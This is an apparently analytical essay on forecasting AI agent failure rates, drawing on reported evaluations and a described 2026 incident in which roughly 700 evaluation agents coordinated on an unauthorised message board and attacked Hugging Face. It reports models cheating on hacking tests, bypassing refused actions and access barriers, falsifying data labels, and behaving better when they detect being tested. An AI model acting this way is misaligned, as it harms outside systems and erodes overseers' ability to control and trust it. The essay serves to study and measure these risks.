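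More capable models don't always break more rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports how often five models broke the rules of hacking tests to get the answer. All five tried to at least some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

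Other tests of Sol and Astra reverse the ranking from AISI's simulation. All but the first row and the last come from OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack on outside software (AISI's simulation) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted in very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an access barrier or warning | 64% | 19% |
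| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety check had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same office work, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |

The first two rows both involve hard hacking tasks with safeguards off, yet Astra looks far more dangerous than Sol in one and far safer in the other. A forecaster who had results from only one of these tests would predict the wrong direction of change for the other. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on copies of the planted-system test, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

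Most results in the table suggest that Astra breaks rules less often. In a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, serious flags also fell from 73 to 34. But Astra may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting. Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rate of misbehavior in its tests strong evidence about the model.

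Anthropic reports a similar decline between models. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

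### Many agents failing together

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI traced the incident to especially difficult problems in a benchmark called ExploitGym. After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

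That could count as 700 failures among 1,200 agents, or 58%, or as one failure in one evaluation. The rule of three and similar formulas would treat the evaluation as 1,200 independent trials. If any two agents' results have a correlation of ρ, then *n* agents provide only as much information about the average rate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,200 agents, a correlation of just 0.01 reduces the effective number to about 92. A correlation of 0.1 reduces it to ten.

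Agents can fail in the same way because they share a weakness. Four of Anthropic's seven harmful runs were attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the same exercise, and all four attacked the same company, whose name was similar to the fictional target's. These agents had no contact with one another, but they were the same model in the same situation.

Agents can also influence each other, so the failure rate depends on how many are running. Suppose that each agent that breaks the rules has a 0.1% chance of drawing in each other agent it can reach. Among 100 agents, each rule-breaker draws in about 0.1 others on average, so the rule-breaking soon dies out. Among 1,200, each draws in about 1.2, and a single failure can spread to hundreds. A test with 100 agents would not reveal this risk, however many times the company repeated it.

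OpenAI has since tested for this tendency. In one test, agents could find a message board with instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If that holds in practice, failures should spread less easily among Astra agents. But the tests don't cover communication among one user's own agents in Codex, although OpenAI has seen this internally.

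### Models that never reach the public

The record of deployed agents also leaves out models that developers hold back. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that safeguards might not be enough for future models.

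If developers withhold the models that do worst in tests, deployed agents will look safer than the full series of models would. This is good for customers, but it makes the trend in deployed agents' failures depend on developers' willingness to delay a release. If competition made developers less willing, failures among deployed agents could rise suddenly even if each new model broke the rules as often as the last.

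Unreleased models can still cause failures. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during testing, so a count of failures during customer use would include none of them. A count of all publicised failures would mix failures from tests of unreleased models with failures of finished products.

### Benchmark scores and real work

In most of the incidents above, an agent broke a rule or exceeded its permissions. Ordinary mistakes, such as a program that doesn't do what the customer needs, are probably far more common, but they rarely make the news. The best evidence about them comes from comparing benchmark scores with the results of real work.

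OpenAI found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human help. If agents completed 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. This fits Naam's argument that agents' 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks has fallen behind the benchmark trend. METR found that project maintainers would reject many code changes that pass a benchmark's automated tests. Those tests may not check whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project.

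Suppose an agent's benchmark score rises from 60% to 90%, and maintainers accept half of the code that passes. Benchmark failures fall by a factor of four, from 40% to 10%. But the share of all code that maintainers accept rises only from 30% to 45%, so real failures fall by about a fifth, from 70% to 55%. Even if the agent had a perfect benchmark score, maintainers would reject half of its code. Forecasting real failures therefore also requires measuring the share of passing code that maintainers accept and whether that share is rising.

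Cheating can widen the gap between benchmark results and what customers get. A benchmark may score an answer as a success even if the agent broke the rules by finding it online or in the grading software, where a customer can't rely on it being available. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to exclude such cases. It warns that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, which is also where a customer is least likely to notice it.

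Other evidence from work and realistic tests is more encouraging. Anthropic's staff intervened less often as success on their hardest tasks rose, rule violations on τ-bench became much rarer, and OpenAI's estimate of unassisted success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled, to 35%. These results make it unlikely that agents have improved only on benchmarks. But a 35% success rate is still far below what unattended work requires, and Anthropic's staff may have intervened less partly because they were watching less closely.

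### The data a real rate would need

A developer could calculate a real failure rate by combining its monitor's findings with a random audit. Suppose that agents complete 10 million tasks in a month. An automatic monitor flags 20,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 3,000 failures. Reviewers also check 10,000 randomly chosen tasks that the monitor didn't flag and find two more failures. The estimated total is

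3,000 + (2 / 10,000) × 9,980,000 ≈ 5,000

or one failure per 2,000 tasks. The monitor caught about 60% of them.

The random audit is the weak point, because two failures are consistent with anywhere from about 240 to 7,200 unflagged failures among all the tasks, so the total could be between about 3,200 and 10,200. A larger audit would narrow the range. The developer could also check more of the tasks in which a mistake would do serious damage, as long as it weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. Without the audit, a better monitor would make the agents seem less reliable only because it detected more of their failures.

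To extrapolate from such figures, outsiders would need them every month for each model version, along with the number of tasks and irreversible actions. They would also need separate counts by task type, the agent's permissions and the amount of human review, so that they don't mistake a change in how people use agents for a change in the model. The figures should include both the errors that a person or an automatic check stopped and those that took effect, because calculating the catch rate requires both.

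Each failure would need a severity rating and a label linking it to others with the same cause, so that readers could count the Hugging Face attack as either one event or 700. Everyone reporting failures would also need to define them the same way. Anthropic has shown that a developer can search hundreds of millions of transcripts, and it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation of its incidents. That agreement initially lasts eight weeks, but measuring a trend would require the same access and definitions for years.
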